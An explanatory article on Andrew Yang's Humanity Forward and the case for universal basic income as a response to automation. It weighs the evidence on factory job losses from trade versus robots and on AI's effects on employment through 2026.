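# Humanity Forward and the case for universal basic income as an answer to job loss from automation and AI

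## Humanity Forward, Yang's book and the argument from lost jobs to cash

The entrepreneur Andrew Yang founded Humanity Forward, a nonprofit organization in Washington, D.C., on 5 March 2020, three weeks after he ended his campaign for the Democratic presidential nomination. Its purpose was to keep promoting the campaign's main idea, a universal basic income (UBI), which is a regular cash payment to every adult with no income test or work requirement. Yang's main argument for UBI was based on automation, the use of machines or software, including artificial intelligence (AI), to do work previously done by people. He expected automation to destroy jobs faster than the economy could create new ones, and concluded that Americans would need an income that did not come from a job. By the end of 2021 the organization was campaigning mainly for families with children, while Yang has continued to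 make the original argument on his own behalf.

### The book and the campaign

Yang studied economics and political science at Brown University and then law at Columbia, according to *Andrew Yang*, a biography on the website of the Forward Party, which he later founded. He later started Venture for America, a fellowship program that helped young entrepreneurs set up businesses in American cities. In a March 2018 interview, the Carnegie Council's *The Case for Universal Basic Income, with Andrew Yang*, he traced his views to six years of that work in places such as Detroit, Cleveland and St. Louis. The new businesses he saw there hired a few engineers and college graduates but had little work for the high school graduates whom the factories had once employed.

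Yang's book *The War on Normal People* came out on 3 April 2018. He uses the phrase "Great Displacement" for the loss of jobs and the shrinking of local economies, which he blames on finance and globalization as well as technology. (Displacement in the narrower sense used here is the loss of a job, or of a chance to be hired, because a machine or program does the work.) He expects the damage to spread from factories to offices, doubts that displaced workers can solve the problem by retraining, and proposes $1,000 a month for every adult citizen. He also wants the government to judge the economy by measures such as mental health and children's success, because output can rise while a growing number of people get no share of it. Reviewing the book for *The Wall Street Journal*, the Harvard economist Edward Glaeser shared Yang's worry about work but rejected his remedy. He wrote that a country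 in which two-thirds of the people lived off a UBI would be "a true horror".

By then Yang was already a candidate. According to BuzzFeed News' *Andrew Yang Is Launching A Political Group To Cement His Ideas*, he entered the race in November 2017 and stayed until the New Hampshire primary in February 2020, longer than several governors and senators. Bailey reports in *Andrew Yang launches new nonprofit and ponders a presidential endorsement* that more than 400,000 people gave him roughly $38 million, over half of it in contributions of $200 or less.

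The campaign called its version of UBI the Freedom Dividend. It would pay $1,000 a month, or $12,000 a year, to every US citizen over 18, starting in January 2021. The campaign set out the terms in a list of questions and answers, Yang 2020's *The Freedom Dividend, Defined*. Non-citizens would get nothing. Retired people would keep their Social Security pensions and disabled veterans would keep their benefits, with the $1,000 on top. People on welfare or food stamps would have to choose between those benefits and the cash, so a poor household that gave up benefits would gain less than $1,000 a month. Guaranteed income differs from UBI in giving unconditional cash only to a chosen group, usually people on low incomes. Most American trials test guaranteed income, not UBI.

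### The argument in five steps

In the campaign's own figures, the case for the Freedom Dividend runs as follows.

1. Automation has already taken four million American factory jobs since 2000.
2. One American worker in three is at risk of losing a job to new technology within 12 years, which from 2018 means by about 2030.
3. In earlier waves of automation new jobs made up for the old ones. This time they will not come quickly enough or in large enough numbers.
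4. Retraining does not work on a large scale.
5. Everyone therefore needs an income that does not depend on a job, and the gains from automation should pay for it, chiefly through a value-added tax (VAT), which governments collect at each stage of production and sale.

Yang explained to the Carnegie Council how he arrived at his figure of four million jobs lost to automation. Manufacturing employment fell from about 17 million to 12 million between 2000 and 2015, and he attributed 80 percent of that loss to automation. Employment statistics establish the total loss but not automation's share of it, and economists disagree about how much trade caused.

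The one-in-three figure is a forecast, and the campaign worded it in two ways. In the opening lines of its explanation, Yang 2020 wrote that a third of workers "are at risk of losing their jobs". A few paragraphs later, it wrote that "the smartest people in the world" were predicting that a third of working Americans "will lose their job". The first wording is compatible with far fewer lost jobs, because a worker can be at risk for decades and still retire from the same job.

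The argument depends mostly on the forecast that new jobs will come too slowly. If they do come in time, the first two steps describe a painful transition, and temporary help for the people it hurts might be enough. Yang supported this forecast less well than the rest of his argument. He pointed to the labor force participation rate, the share of adults who have a job or are looking for one, which was about 63 percent, its lowest in several decades, while the headline unemployment rate was 4.2 percent. But participation also falls when a population ages or young people study for longer, so the low rate fits his forecast but isn't strong evidence for it. He also dismissed the comparison with the Industrial Revolution, which he thought was less dramatic, affected fewer industries and still caused serious unrest.

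The campaign cited poor results from past retraining programs. In Trade Adjustment Assistance, the federal program for displaced manufacturing workers, 37 percent of participants ended up working in the field for which they had retrained. In Michigan's No Worker Left Behind program, a third of participants remained unemployed, compared with 40 percent of their peers who had not enrolled. These results are poor, but the campaign made them sound somewhat worse than they are. The 37 percent leaves out anyone who retrained for one trade and found work in another, and the Michigan participants did slightly better than their peers. Yang 2020 also predicted that retraining would be difficult in the future because many of the workers most at risk are middle-aged and in bad health, employers prefer younger people, and the job a course prepares them for may have changed or disappeared by the time they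 finish. Someone would also have to decide which workers deserve retraining when, for example, a mall closes.

The last step in the argument is a choice of policy. A government could accept the earlier steps and still pay only the people who lose their jobs, or hire them itself. The campaign therefore needed separate reasons for paying everyone. It argued that a universal payment carries no stigma, gives nobody a reason to stay below an income limit, and needs no officials to check who qualifies. Yang told the Carnegie Council that income tax is a poor way to collect the gains of automation, because robots earn no wages and large technology companies are good at avoiding tax on their profits. A VAT falls on each transaction and is harder to avoid. He also objected to the phrase "government program", because he saw citizens as the country's shareholders and the payment as their dividend.

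His interviewer, Stephanie Sy, asked how a monthly check deals with a shortage of work, which is probably the most awkward question for this part of the case. Yang granted that UBI was "only one facet" of a solution and said it might let people redefine what they work for. The small size of the payment adds to the difficulty. To critics who feared that recipients would stop working, the campaign replied that $12,000 a year is "barely enough to live on in many places", and Yang compared it to a wage of $6 an hour. That is a fair reply, but it also means that the payment would help a truck driver whose occupation disappeared but come nowhere near replacing his pay.

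Much of the campaign's case would hold even if the forecasts of job loss turned out wrong. The campaign argued that cash would reduce poverty and let workers refuse bad wages and abusive conditions. On the position of workers, Yang 2020 cited figures showing that productivity had risen 72 percent since 1973 and wages 9 percent. The campaign also promised more new businesses, more time for unpaid care, and better health, citing a Canadian experiment in which hospitalizations fell by 8.5 percent. It quoted earlier supporters, including Martin Luther King Jr., who in 1967 wanted a guaranteed income to abolish poverty. But several of these reasons, especially reducing poverty, support cash for people who have little money more directly than cash for everyone.

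### From cash grants to family policy

When the group launched, Johnson's *Andrew Yang creates new organization focused on data privacy, UBI* described the $1,000 a month as both a response to automation and a way to reduce poverty and inequality. The launch release, which the local news site AllOnGeorgia printed, focused more on technology and described an economic shift "that's just beginning". In it, the group promised UBI pilots, a "Future of Work" summit with leaders from the technology industry and Washington, a podcast, outreach to nonvoters, and money for candidates who embraced UBI. The group also pledged $500,000 for a pilot in one town in New York State, which became the trial in Hudson. Yang registered it as a 501(c)(4), a type of nonprofit that may raise and spend unlimited sums and need not name its donors, though his former campaign manager told BuzzFeed News that it planned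 to disclose the major ones.

The pandemic changed the plan within weeks. Later that March the group announced $1,000 each for 1,000 working poor households in the Bronx, all clients of a financial counseling charity, according to Neighborhood Trust's *Humanity Forward Coronavirus Relief Fund To Gift UBI* (2020). The local station News 12 later reported that the families had received the money; one man spent his on groceries and on help for his congregation. Jack Dorsey, then head of Twitter, gave $5 million for grants of $250 to nearly 20,000 people, according to The Hill's *Jack Dorsey giving $5 million to Andrew Yang for COVID-19 relief ‘micro-grants’*. Although the title of the Bronx release used the term, none of these payments were UBI, because they were made once and went to people in need.

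With Congress deadlocked over further relief, Yang and his staff approached more than 60 members of both chambers about a new round of stimulus checks. In *Andrew Yang jumps into Hill debate to press for bipartisan stimulus checks*, Daniels called this the movement's first venture onto Capitol Hill. ProPublica's *Lobbying by Humanity Forward* lists the Coronavirus Assistance for American Families Act, which David McKinley, a West Virginia Republican, sponsored in 2020 and Lisa Blunt Rochester, a Delaware Democrat, sponsored in the next Congress. The relief package of December 2020 included $166 billion in direct payments, and the group credited its "congressional allies" in a statement in Atlanta Daily World's *Second Round of Stimulus Checks Secured in Final Relief Deal* (2020). How much credit they deserve is hard to say, since Congress had already approved $1,200 checks in March, before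 the group had lobbied for any. In January 2021 Humanity Forward backed payments of $500 a month for four months, and Roll Call (2021) noted that a monthly schedule would bring pandemic relief a step closer to Yang's UBI.

The expanded child tax credit of 2021 was the closest the group came to a regular federal payment. For six months, the government sent eligible families $300 a month for each child under six and $250 for each older child under 18. Like a UBI, the payments were monthly and had no work requirement, but they went only to families with children. When the House voted to extend them, Humanity Forward (2021) called the payments a "critical lifeline" for parents and the economy, and it kept campaigning after the last one in December.

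By February 2022 Humanity Forward's case for cash had changed, and robots and software were no longer part of it. Humanity Forward (2022) argued that parents had used the money to budget for food, child care and clothing while prices rose. It cited a Washington University in St. Louis analysis of census survey data, which found that some 300,000 low-income parents had started small businesses during the months of payment and that parents' employment showed no significant change. The group took the employment result as a sign that the money had helped more parents pay for child care and keep working, but a finding of no change supports the more modest conclusion that the payments did not drive parents out of work. On an undated fundraising page, which must come from early in this shift, Humanity Forward still asked sponsors to help "make universal basic income a reality", but the reason it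 gave was that eight million Americans had slipped into poverty.

Paolo Mastrangelo, a former corporate lobbyist who ran the group's policy work, said in an interview that it had begun "as an anti-poverty organization", which leaves out the "Future of Work" summit and the thinking behind it (Mastrangelo, 2022, *Humanity Forward Looks For Bipartisan Progress on Family Issues*). While working on the child tax credit, he and his colleagues concluded that Democrats could not pass an extension alone, so they started talking to Republicans. The Republicans were more interested than they had expected, but reluctant to call such policies "anti-poverty". The group therefore set out to become a bipartisan lobby, "something like a Chamber of Commerce or Business Roundtable for families". It worked with Senator Mitt Romney's staff on his plan for family benefits and with the senators who were rewriting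 the Electoral Count Act, the law on how Congress counts presidential electors' votes. In November 2022 it announced a campaign for paid family leave.

Humanity Forward has shown few signs of activity since then. A June 2026 copy of its news page shows nothing newer than 1 February 2024, when the House passed a tax package that included a temporary extension of the child tax credit. Its home page offers bipartisan ideas for families and mentions neither UBI nor automation. Tax filings in ProPublica's *Humanity Forward Inc* show expenses of $3.9 million in 2020, $3.6 million in 2022 and about $300,000 in 2024, with $3.3 million in net assets at the end of 2024. Siviq's detailed copy of the 2024 return lists one grant, $50,000 to a Texas group for paid leave advocacy.

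Some of the money and staff time moved to a new cause. In 2023 Humanity Forward gave $500,000 to American Policy Ventures Action, according to Grantable's *American Policy Ventures Action Inc*. Liam deClive-Lowe, Humanity Forward's executive director, is also president and co-founder of American Policy Ventures, which tries to make it less risky for politicians to work across party lines. Commonwealth Club World Affairs' *Breaking the Polarization Trap*, an announcement for a January 2026 talk, gives him both titles, so Humanity Forward had not formally closed by then. It is unclear whether it still does much. ProPublica notes that the organization is missing from the tax authority's latest list of exempt organizations, but warns that the summary may be out of date.

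Yang had stepped down as president on 21 December 2020, before his run for mayor of New York. He later sat on the board of the group's sister charity from March 2022 to July 2023, according to ProPublica's *Humanity Forward Foundation*, and held no post in either body in 2024. His own views changed less than the organization's. In Stanford HAI's *Radical Proposal* (2021), he was still proposing $1,000 a month to prevent an economic crisis caused by automation, while Humanity Forward was defending the child tax credit as protection against rising prices. In June 2026 he argued that AI was holding down wages (Herrera, *Andrew Yang says the next startup wave isn't building AI*, 2026). In August he linked AI to a new proposal to give families cash (Scripps News, *Andrew Yang proposes $15K for families as AI transforms US economy*, 2026).

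## Factory employment statistics: automation or trade?

Yang blamed automation for four million of the factory jobs that the United States lost after 2000. Houseman (2018), in *Understanding the Decline of U.S. Manufacturing Employment*, counted 3.4 million factory jobs lost between 2000 and 2007 and nearly five million by 2016, more than 28 percent of the total. According to Reason's *Presidential Candidate Andrew Yang Is Wrong About the Future of Work*, Yang explained Donald Trump's election at a New York rally in 2019 by saying that "we automated away 4 million manufacturing jobs" in Michigan, Ohio and other swing states. If those states had lost four million, the rest of the country would have lost fewer than one million of the nearly five million that Houseman counted.

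### The debate with Warren

Senator Elizabeth Warren of Massachusetts had called it a myth that automation was to blame for job losses. At the Democratic debate in Westerville, Ohio, on 15 October 2019, the moderator, CNN's Erin Burnett, asked her why Ohio's workers shouldn't worry. Warren replied that "the principal reason has been bad trade policy", which she blamed on multinational corporations. Yang responded by pointing to self-serve kiosks in every McDonald's and to friends in California who were testing self-driving trucks. Greenberg (2019), in the PolitiFact check *What's the manufacturing job killer, automation or trade?*, thought the two were partly discussing different jobs, since Warren meant the factory jobs of the past and Yang mostly meant cashiers and drivers in the future.

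The Associated Press sided with Yang in *Do candidates' claims in the Democratic debate hold up?*, writing that "economists mostly blame those job losses on automation and robots, not trade deals." It attributed 88 percent of the factory jobs lost between 2000 and 2010 to automation. Several economists immediately objected, but the AP stood by its story. Melissa Kearney of the University of Maryland, who had just reviewed the research on falling employment, said in The Hill's *Warren, Yang fight over automation divides experts* that the verdict "strikes me as incorrect." Paul Krugman wrote that Warren was "more right than the supposed fact-checkers" and called Yang's problem imaginary.

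Other fact-checkers were more cautious. NPR's *Do Robots Or Trade Threaten American Workers More?* found good evidence for Warren's claim but no consensus. It quoted David Autor, an economist at MIT, who said automation and productivity growth played a huge role in shrinking manufacturing's share of employment over the whole postwar period. But he said "trade was more to blame" for the collapse after 1999, when all four million of the job losses Yang cites occurred.

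### The Ball State study

The AP and Yang's campaign both took the 88 percent figure from *The Myth and the Reality of Manufacturing in America* (Hicks and Devaraj, 2015), a short study from Ball State University in Indiana. Citations usually date the study to 2017 because the university released it again after the 2016 election.

Hicks and Devaraj calculated that American factories would have needed about 20.3 million workers to make their 2010 output at the productivity of 2000. Factories actually employed 12.1 million, so they list the other 8.2 million jobs as "not filled due to productivity". That is well above the 5.6 million jobs that factories lost.

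A made-up example shows how this happens. Suppose 100 workers make 100 units. Ten years later, output is 110 units and each worker makes 1.4 times as much, so the factory needs 110 ÷ 1.4, or about 79 workers, and has lost 21 jobs. At the old productivity, 110 units would have taken 110 workers, so the method attributes 110 − 79 = 31 lost jobs to productivity. Ten of those jobs never existed, but the method counts them because it assumes that customers would have bought 110 units even if the factory's productivity had not risen and its prices had not fallen. Hicks and Devaraj acknowledge this and ask readers to treat their figure as an illustration.

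The 88 percent comes from a separate calculation that divides the actual losses among causes. It attributes 87.8 percent to productivity and 13.4 percent to trade, with a small offset from growing demand at home. This split is hard to reconcile with the 8.2 million figure. In furniture, output per worker rose by only 5.6 percent over the decade, so the study lists about 22,000 jobs not filled because of productivity, against 328,000 lost. Yet the split assigns 81 percent of the furniture losses to productivity. For glass, cement and other mineral products, the study lists 25,000 jobs not filled because of productivity, against 177,000 lost, but the split assigns 90 percent of the losses to productivity. Hicks and Devaraj adjusted the split for purchases of materials, but they describe that adjustment as small in most industries and do not explain gaps of this size.

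Even if the 88 percent figure is sound, it refers to productivity, but the AP and Yang attributed it to automation. Hicks told NPR that the two differ because better-educated workers and more efficient processes also raise output per worker. He still thought productivity mattered much more than trade.

### What productivity figures measure

Susan Houseman, an economist at the Upjohn Institute in Michigan, had published the most detailed attack on this kind of reasoning a year before the debate, and Warren's jobs plan cited her. She focused mainly on the computer and electronics industry. When buyers will pay 15 percent more for a new computer because it is faster, government statisticians count 100 of the new machines as 115 of the old. Houseman thinks they are right to do so, but the adjustment greatly increases the totals. Between 1977 and 2016, the measured output of the computer industry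 grew by 19,257 percent, while the rest of manufacturing grew by 45 percent. Much of the computer industry's growth reflects better chips, which do not necessarily take fewer people to make.

Houseman showed how much depends on the computer industry by examining why factory employment had grown more slowly than private employment as a whole since 1977. Faster productivity growth accounts for 85 percent of the gap with computers in the data, but 39 percent without them, when slow growth in factory output accounts for the rest. The Ball State study has the same problem. It lists 3.9 million computer industry jobs as unfilled because of productivity, a claim Houseman called "absurd". That is nearly half of the study's total of 8.2 million and more than five times the number of jobs the industry lost.

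The pattern is milder in the car industry. From 2000 to 2007, the number of vehicles made in the United States fell by nearly 5 percent a year, while the industry's measured output rose by about 3.5 percent a year. Quality adjustment explains part of the difference, and the shift of some parts and assembly work to other countries probably does too.

Her other objection, that trade itself can raise productivity, is probably more damaging to Yang because it applies to every industry. In another invented case, two plants employ 50 workers each. One makes 30 units by hand and the other makes 70 with machines it has owned for years. Cheap imports close the first plant. The country now makes 70 units with 50 workers, so output per worker has risen from 1 to 1.4 although nobody has installed a new machine. The Ball State method would attribute 20 of the 50 lost jobs to productivity, when imports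 caused all of them. Something like this happened in wooden bedroom and dining room furniture, where employment halved between 1997 and 2007. One of the big surviving plants had started importing all its wooden furniture from China.

Automation may still have eliminated factory jobs, but economists can't use productivity figures to work out how many. They need to compare places or industries that had more automation with others that had less.

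### Estimates for imports and robots

The best-known comparisons concern China, whose exports to the United States surged after Congress made normal trade relations permanent and China joined the World Trade Organization in 2001. Autor and his co-authors divided the country into local labor markets, called commuting zones, and scored each by how much its existing industries competed with the growing Chinese imports. They used China's exports to other rich countries to separate China's rising capacity from changes in American demand. Import competition accounted for 55 percent of the fall in the share of the population employed in manufacturing between 2000 and 2019, according to *On the Persistence of the China Shock* (Autor, Dorn and Hanson, 2021).

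In *Robots and Jobs* (2020), Daron Acemoglu and Pascual Restrepo used a similar design for industrial robots, and their results are the best support for Yang's side. They scored each zone by its industries in earlier decades and by how fast those industries adopted robots in European countries that were ahead of the United States. Zones with high scores had shown no unusual trend in employment or wages between 1970 and 1990, but fell behind afterward. Acemoglu and Restrepo estimated that one more robot per thousand workers lowers the share of the population in work by 0.39 percentage points locally. Nationally, the share falls by 0.2 points, or 3.3 jobs per robot, and wages fall by 0.42 percent. The national employment effect is smaller because cheaper goods benefit other areas.

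Robots reduced employment, and new jobs elsewhere did not fully make up for it. But the United States had few robots, and MIT Sloan put the total loss implied by Acemoglu and Restrepo's paper at about 400,000 jobs. Yang cannot easily attribute the rest of the losses he blames on automation to other machines, since Acemoglu and Restrepo found no such harm from other information technology or from capital investment in general.

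In *Explaining the Decline in the US Employment-to-Population Ratio*, Abraham and Kearney (2020) compare job losses from Chinese imports and robots between 1999 and 2018. For imports, they used an existing estimate of 2.37 million jobs lost by 2011 and did not extend it to later years because newer research had found no net effect after 2007. For robots, they multiplied the increase of about 200,000 robots nationwide by 5.6 jobs lost per robot, which gave 1.1 million. The 5.6 came from an earlier version of the robot study, and the final version's figure of 3.3 would give about 660,000. Both robot totals cover the whole economy, so the number of factory jobs lost to robots should be lower. Abraham and Kearney describe their estimates as rough, but even the highest robot estimate is little more than a quarter of Yang's four million.

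*You Autor Know* (2025), an article from the free-market American Enterprise Institute, collected later studies that corrected the data or methods of the China research. These studies often found effects on factory jobs less than half as large, and a few found that imports helped some manufacturers by making their parts cheaper. The article also noted that comparing zones shows only how much worse the exposed ones did than the others, so calculating a national total requires further assumptions. A month later, Autor, Dorn and Hanson (2025) restated in *How the China trade shock impacted U.S. manufacturing workers and labor markets* their view that Chinese competition had put "immense pressure" on American manufacturing.

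If the critics are right, Warren's case is weaker, but Yang's isn't much stronger. A smaller loss to Chinese imports leaves more of the five million lost jobs unexplained, and automation is only one possible cause. Houseman's review includes an estimate that the strong dollar eliminated 1.5 million factory jobs between 1995 and 2008, and another that multinational companies' purchases of parts from abroad account for 13 percent of the decline from 1993 to 2011. These estimates overlap with each other and with the China figures, so they can't simply be added up. The objection about national totals also applies to the robot study, which compares the same kind of zones and uses a model to estimate national effects from local ones.

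It may not be possible to cleanly separate the effects of automation and trade on factory employment. The threat of Chinese competition led some American firms to invest in labor-saving machinery, and better communications made it easier to move production abroad. Fort, Pierce and Schott (2018), in *New Perspectives on the Decline of US Manufacturing Employment*, found support for both explanations in detailed company data and stressed how hard it is to estimate how much of the overall decline each caused. Fort told Greenberg that it "really is not possible" to separate the two.

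Some of the trade research supports Yang's argument, though he seldom used it. Workers who lost factory jobs to imports mostly did not move into other work. According to Stanford SCCEI's *The China Shock and Its Enduring Effects*, layoffs turned almost one for one into long-term unemployment, and the damage lasted for a decade after the shock peaked in 2010. Yang was probably wrong about what destroyed most of the jobs, but he had good reason to doubt that new ones would come soon enough for the people who lost them.

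### Slow productivity growth and missing workers

Yang's critics also argued that productivity, or output per hour, was growing too slowly in 2019 for machines to be replacing people quickly. An op-ed in the Washington Post put productivity growth at just over 1 percent a year since 2005, against almost 3 percent in the decade before. In CEPR's *Making Andrew Yang Smarter* (2019), the economist Dean Baker wrote that factories had lost few jobs between 1970 and 2000 and had gained some since 2010, so anyone who blamed automation had to explain why it cut so many jobs only in the decade when the trade deficit doubled.

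This is a good argument against the idea that automation was speeding up in 2019. It works less well against the four million figure, because productivity was still growing fast in the early 2000s, when factory employment began to collapse. For those years, Baker's point about timing is the stronger argument.

One of Yang's two replies was that displaced workers end up in less productive jobs, which lowers the average. The columnist Noah Smith rebutted this in Bloomberg Opinion's *Andrew Yang's Math on the Robot Takeover Doesn't Check Out*. In a version of his example with illustrative numbers, 100 workers make 100 units, and robots take over the work of 20 of them. If those 20 become janitors whose work is worth 0.3 units each, the same 100 people produce 106 units, so productivity rises by 6 percent. It would rise more if they found better jobs.

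The other reply was that the low unemployment rate hides people who have given up looking for work, as low labor force participation shows. But by Smith's logic this makes the puzzle worse, because if the 20 workers leave the labor force altogether, 80 people produce 100 units and productivity jumps by 25 percent. Smith also pointed out that the share of prime-age people with jobs was close to its record high.

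Still, some people were missing from the workforce. Abraham and Kearney studied the share of all people aged 16 and over who had a job, which over long periods moves much like participation. It fell by 3.8 percentage points between 1999 and 2018. Population aging alone would have produced a fall of that size. Lower employment among people under 55 would have cut the share by another 2.7 points, but higher employment among older people offset this. Much of the decline among the young came from students, who can hardly be counted as displaced by automation. Among people aged 25 to 54, however, employment fell by about two points, a decline that the headline unemployment rate can fail to show.

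Abraham and Kearney attribute 0.43 points of the decline in the national rate to robots and 0.92 points to Chinese imports. Using the final robot estimate would reduce the 0.43 to about a quarter of a point. Men's participation had also been falling since the early 1950s, long before industrial robots were common. Yang was right that low unemployment did not mean everyone was fine, but the missing workers are weak evidence that automation in particular was the cause.

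Official productivity figures may be too low, which would weaken the critics' case somewhat. Chicago Booth's *Is US undercounting manufacturing productivity growth* describes research based on consumer prices that found the usual measures have dramatically understated manufacturing's performance. But investment figures support the critics. Mandel noted in *Are the weak manufacturing productivity numbers an accurate reflection of reality?* that capital per hour of factory work had risen by only 4 percent since 2009, less than would be expected if manufacturers were rushing to automate.

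### From robots to AI

The robot research shows that a labor-saving technology can reduce total employment, not merely move workers between jobs. This matters for AI because it means new jobs don't always make up for lost ones within a few years. But the size of the effect doesn't carry over to AI, because the robots in these studies weld, paint, assemble and pack, and the car industry alone uses 38 percent of them. The studies are of little use for predicting how many bookkeepers or programmers a company will need once software can do much of their work. Autor told NPR in 2019 that automation might matter as much as trade, or more, "in the long run".

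The methods will also be harder to apply to AI. Acemoglu and Restrepo could measure the effect of robots because some industries adopted them years before others and those industries were clustered in certain places. Office software can spread across the country in months, which leaves fewer unaffected places to compare. Job totals are published quickly, but a fall in employment looks much the same whether AI, a recession or foreign competition caused it.

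Years of slow productivity growth would be strong evidence against mass displacement by AI, because output per hour would have to rise if AI were replacing workers on a large scale while output held up. Fast growth would be much weaker evidence for displacement, since better products and the closure of weak firms can also cause it.

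## Forecasts of job loss and the employment data of 2025 and 2026

Yang's case for cash payments depended more on the job losses he expected than on the factory jobs already lost. His campaign warned in 2018 that one in three American workers would lose their jobs to technology within 12 years, or by about 2030. With about four years to go, the United States has more jobs than it had in 2023. But companies are hiring fewer young people for the kinds of office work that AI can do, and economists disagree about how much of this decline is due to AI.

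### The origin of the one-in-three forecast

The campaign credited the forecast to unnamed "experts." The source was probably *Jobs Lost, Jobs Gained* (2017), published by the consulting firm McKinsey's research arm, the McKinsey Global Institute, four months before Yang's book. *Jobs Lost, Jobs Gained* estimated that between 16 million and 54 million Americans, or about a tenth to a third of an expected workforce of 166 million, would have to move into a different category of occupation by 2030 to find work. The estimate of a third assumes that employers automate as fast as the study considered possible. At the slowest pace it considered, fewer than 10 million people worldwide would have to switch. The study described its figures as scenarios, not forecasts.

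McKinsey wrote that up to a third of American workers "may need to find work in new occupations." The campaign made the stronger claim that a third "will lose their job." The two claims differ less than their wording suggests, because people who leave a shrinking occupation have often lost a job first. McKinsey expected automation to displace more people than would have to change occupation. It estimated that 400 million to 800 million people would be displaced worldwide, of whom 75 million to 375 million would need a different category of work and the rest would find another job of the same broad kind.

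Yang departed further from the study when he said that new jobs would not come quickly enough or in large enough numbers. McKinsey's economic model projected that the United States would be at or very near full employment in 2030, though that result wasn't guaranteed. In a separate count of jobs lost and gained, the researchers relied on extra investment and entirely new occupations to provide enough American jobs. They also warned that if displaced workers took years to find work, unemployment would rise for a time and wages would end up lower than otherwise. They mentioned universal basic income as one way to supplement earnings. The study therefore supports Yang's worry about a painful transition, but not his prediction of too few jobs at the end of it.

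Others exaggerated the study before he did. The Las Vegas Review-Journal ran its story under the headline *A third of the US workforce could soon be replaced by robots*, although the reporter wrote only that nearly a third of workers might need to learn new skills or change fields.

### From tasks to lost jobs

Forecasters usually start with tasks, because machines rarely take over a whole occupation at once. The McKinsey Global Institute examined more than 800 occupations and judged that existing technology could do about half of all paid activities worldwide, but that fewer than 5 percent of occupations consisted entirely of such activities. The researchers then made assumptions about how fast employers would adopt the technology, given its cost, local wages, regulation and public acceptance. Depending on the speed of adoption, machines would take over anywhere from almost none to 30 percent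 of the world's working hours by 2030. The middle scenario, 15 percent, is equivalent to 400 million full-time jobs. The researchers also estimated how much new work would come from rising incomes, aging populations and investment, and compared losses with gains in each occupation.

The number of jobs forecast to be displaced can differ widely from the number of layoffs, as an invented example shows. Suppose a company has 100 bookkeeping clerks, software could do 40 percent of their work, and the company uses it for half of that. The software then does 20 percent of the work, so a forecaster would count 20 displaced jobs. The company might dismiss 20 clerks, or it might leave posts empty as people retire. If the cheaper service brings in 50 percent more orders, the company needs 120 clerks (150 × 0.8), 20 more than before.

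Since the release of ChatGPT in November 2022, economists have often used AI exposure scores, which estimate how much of an occupation's work AI could do. Some scores come from rating each task in a government database of occupations, and others come from records of what people use AI for. Neither kind measures customer demand, so employment can still grow in an occupation with a high score. The opinion article *AI is breaking the career ladder. We need a career lattice* (Greathouse, 2026) cites an International Labour Organization study which found that one in four workers worldwide had a job with some exposure to generative AI. The study concluded that most of these jobs were more likely to change than to disappear.

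A forecast that an occupation will shrink gives little indication of how many people will lose work. In 2019, McKinsey researchers found that almost 40 percent of American jobs were in occupations likely to shrink by 2030, according to MPR News (2019). That share includes every job in those occupations, even if only a few of them are lost.

McKinsey has sharply lowered its estimates of how many Americans will have to change jobs. In 2023 the estimate was nearly 12 million by 2030, according to Business Insider's *4 careers where workers will have to change jobs by 2030* (2023). The latest estimate, in *Workforce in motion* (Ramírez, Ellingrud and colleagues, 2026), is about 11 million over the next decade, with a range of 6 million to 16 million. The 2017 range started at 16 million. The comparison is rough because the studies cover different periods and may define a job change differently.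 But McKinsey lowered its estimates while AI was improving enormously, which suggests that they depend heavily on assumptions about adoption and demand.

Ramírez and colleagues still expect automation to remove work equivalent to about 36 million American jobs by 2035, while growth creates demand for more than 40 million. But they find that only one in seven of the workers who have to change jobs could do so with little or no retraining, and that about 85 percent of the growing jobs require a credential. These findings give some support to Yang's doubts about retraining, though the researchers reject his expectation of a general job shortage.

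### Young workers and the hiring slowdown

The most detailed American evidence on AI and employment comes from payroll records. *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026) tracks full-time workers at a fixed group of companies that use the payroll firm ADP. The data cover 3.5 million to 5 million people each month from January 2021 to June 2026. The paper ranks occupations by AI exposure, divides them into five groups, and compares how employment in each group has changed since November 2022.

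They found no sign of widespread displacement. Employment in the whole sample rose by about 6 percent, and even the most exposed fifth of occupations grew by about 4 percent. Workers aged 22 to 25 were the exception. Between November 2022 and June 2026, their employment fell by about 11 percent in the two most exposed fifths and rose by about 10 percent in the other three. For every 100 young workers at the start, the more exposed occupations had 89 at the end and the less exposed had 110. The study's best-known figure, a gap of 19 percent, is how far 89 falls below 110. About half of that gap comes from growth in less exposed jobs, so the figure doesn't mean that 19 percent of young workers in exposed jobs lost them.

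Companies opened this gap mainly by hiring fewer young people, not by dismissing more of them. The decline was concentrated in occupations where people mostly use AI to do tasks for them, while employment held steady or rose where they mostly use it as an aid. Brynjolfsson and colleagues suggest that AI can more easily replace knowledge learned from books and courses, which is most of what a new graduate has to offer, than knowledge gained through years of practice. They found little change in base pay, which weighs against Yang's argument in June 2026 that AI was holding down wages, though pay may react later.

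Critics objected as soon as the first version of the study appeared in August 2025, according to Fortune (2026). They pointed out that interest rates had risen sharply and technology companies had hired too many people during the pandemic, so young programmers might have struggled even without AI. The economists answer this fairly well, because the gap remains when they exclude technology firms and computer occupations, and when they account for interest rates and remote work. The gap was 15 percent by the same measure in July 2025, so it has kept widening long after interest rates peaked.

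Other objections are harder to answer. Employment in more and less exposed occupations had already diverged at times before ChatGPT, especially around the pandemic, although the exposed occupations had returned to roughly their earlier relative position by November 2022. The gap also shrinks when the economists control for education. This may be because graduates are having a bad few years for some other reason, or because AI does well at what colleges teach and so affects graduates more. The ADP sample overrepresents large companies and exposed occupations, and it shows a bigger gap than national surveys do. The economists describe their results as early indicators and make no causal claim. The age pattern and the link to uses of AI that automate work make it likely that AI is responsible for some of the gap, but nobody yet knows how much.

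A second study, *Fewer Rungs, New Bridges*, covered office work as a whole. The Burning Glass Institute, a labor-market research group, produced it in November 2026 with RAISE US, which former Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo co-founded. According to *1m+ missing jobs* (Irwin and Brown, 2026), the researchers extended the 2005–2019 growth trend in white-collar employment to the present and got about 33.4 million jobs. The actual number was about 31.9 million, leaving 1.5 million "missing." White-collar employment has fallen by about 700,000, or roughly 2 percent, since April 2023, while the rest of the economy has added 4.4 million jobs. Like the Stanford economists, the researchers think companies are holding back on hiring rather than laying people off.

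This is weaker evidence that AI reduced employment than the payroll study provides, because anything that has slowed office employment since 2019 adds to the gap. The researchers mention higher interest rates and the end of the pandemic hiring boom. The decline also began in April 2023, only five months after the release of ChatGPT. Few companies could have reorganized their offices around it by then, so AI can hardly explain why the decline began.

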